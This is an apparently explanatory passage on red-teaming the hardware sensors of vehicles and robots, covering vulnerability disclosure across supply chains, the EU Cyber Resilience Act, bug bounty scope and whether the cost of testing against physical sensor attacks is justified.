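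Siemens, one of the affected makers, planned no software fix and pointed to new equipment and protocols as the long-term solution. Neil Smith, one of the researchers who reported the flaw, had raised it more than a decade earlier. According to SC Media, the railway association that maintains the standard would not take the flaw seriously unless someone could prove it in real use. Smith expects replacement to take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion, CyberInsider reports. The two outlets differ on whether replacement can begin in 2026 or 2027.

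Because hardware fixes take so long, red teams should test hardware early in a design, even if the software is still too immature for a test of the whole machine. Engineers need to know about a camera flaw before they order cameras for the next five years of robots, whereas a flaw in the detection model can wait until the next update.

### Telling several makers about one flaw

A sensor may pass through a chip maker, a sensor supplier and a vehicle manufacturer before it reaches a customer, so the researcher has to find out who can fix the fault and who else is exposed to it. After Trippel and colleagues reported that sound could control accelerometers, CISA's resulting alert, *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), listed 20 parts from five makers. Four of the makers confirmed the flaw.

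One of them, InvenSense, replied that its newer sensors were less sensitive to vibration, and that designers of devices that use them should deal with deliberate interference through their own designs and choice of parts. This advice is reasonable, since a drone's casing affects how much sound reaches the chip. But it leaves the fix to companies that may never have seen the alert, and the chip maker may not know all of them.

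The list of affected makers can also be wrong at first. In the train case, CISA published its advisory in July 2025 and revised it three times by mid-September. CISA removed Hitachi from the list, then added DPS Electronics and later the affected Siemens products. An operator who checked only the first version could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its own equipment.

Researchers sometimes notify companies throughout the supply chain at once. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes a camera attack that the researchers disclosed to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the chip maker OnSemi, along with a proposed way to detect it. They had tested only public models, so the companies received a warning about a type of design but no proof that their own products failed. A vendor can easily dismiss such a warning. A red team with access to the product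 can make its report harder to dismiss by attaching a recording of the failure.

European law gives less help with research findings than its short deadlines suggest. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026) explains that the deadlines apply only when a malicious actor exploits a flaw or a severe incident occurs, so a research finding does not trigger them.

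The Act excludes vehicles and parts made exclusively for them, because vehicle rules cover both. Under the European Commission's guidance, the Act covers generic parts that also fit other products. On that reading, it could cover a lidar sold to both carmakers and robot companies but would not cover a similar one designed only for cars.

Medam found no provision that requires an independent product maker to tell a carmaker about a flaw. The carmaker has to look for it, and a contract is the only defined way for the two to exchange information. The study classified 75 products, mostly things like chargers, dashcams and trackers. Of these, 26 were third-party products whose flaws could reach a vehicle even though no carmaker's risk assessment included the maker. This should be less of a problem for perception sensors fitted at the factory, because the carmaker has a contract with the supplier.

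That contract should set out how red-team findings will be handled before testing starts. Medam proposes terms for early warning before publication, two-way sharing of evidence of exploitation, joint decisions on who acts, and the date when support ends. For a sensor, the company should also ask for access to raw output and notice of hardware revisions, since an unannounced change of lens or chip can invalidate earlier test results.

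### What vendors reward

Bug bounties show which findings a company will pay outsiders for. On the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, Tesla offers $50,000 to $100,000 for remotely running code on components such as the Autopilot computer. It offers nothing for confusing Autopilot by changing the environment, for instance by adding lines to the road. Tesla may also reduce a reward if an attack is unreliable or depends on unusual conditions, which would count against most physical attacks even if they were eligible.

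When Feldman and colleagues reported the problem with emergency lights, Tesla replied that such modifications were outside its bounty programme but it appreciated hearing about new developments. NHTSA said it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances.

Companies have sensible reasons to exclude roadside tricks from a public bug bounty. Anyone can invent another confusing sign, each claim is expensive to check, and a cash reward might tempt people to experiment in traffic. But a company that excludes these tricks needs another way to find them, such as a contracted red team with a closed track, or it will learn much more about its software than about its sensors.

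### Is the expense justified?

One argument against paying for these tests is that such attacks have rarely been documented in civil life. *Phantom of the ADAS* acknowledged that nobody had yet encountered phantom attacks in the wild, and CISA knew of no public exploitation of the aircraft or train flaws. Researchers have been publishing attacks on car sensors since at least 2015, so criminals have had plenty of time to copy them. Attackers also have easier methods, such as dropping a brick from a bridge onto a car or blocking a delivery robot with a shopping trolley. A company might do more good by spending its lidar-spoofing budget on better brakes or ordinary network security.

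Much of this is persuasive, especially for attacks that require a tracked laser and months of preparation. But the lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack that leaves only a believable sensor reading could pass as a software error. This doesn't prove that hidden attacks are common.

The weaknesses that attackers exploit in perception systems also cause accidents with no attacker present. *bAdvertisement* describes one Tesla that slowed to a stop for a Burger King sign and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. Feng and colleagues make the same point about lidar, where a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can produce the same failure.

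Feldman and colleagues began their work because of 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators named driver distraction as a primary cause, and the researchers could not test Tesla's own detection model, so nobody has shown that the emergency vehicles' flashing lights caused the crashes. A test that varies flashing lights at night is still useful, even to a carmaker that isn't concerned about attackers.

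Interference with satellite navigation already happens. In 2013 the FCC proposed fining a driver nearly $32,000 because the jammer he had installed to hide his company truck from his employer had disturbed a satellite-based landing aid at Newark airport. In April 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference had forced two of its planes to turn back. These incidents justify testing how a machine copes with losing its position, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone will spoof a lidar.

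A rough calculation with invented figures can show when testing and repairs are worth the money. Suppose they cost £30,000 and would prevent 40% of the incidents an attack could cause. If each theft from a delivery robot costs the company £400, the company would break even after about 190 attempted thefts. If the machine were a car and the incident a serious injury valued at £2 million, the work would pay for itself once the chance of one such attack over the fleet's life exceeded about 4%. In practice, nobody knows the chance of an attack well.

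Given those numbers, the delivery company should not commission a full programme to protect groceries. It could spend a few days testing cases that are cheap to test and also occur by accident, such as glare, striped railings, flashing lights and loss of satellite navigation. The larger programme would be easier to justify if the robots get heavier or faster, or start crossing roads where a wrong decision could injure someone.
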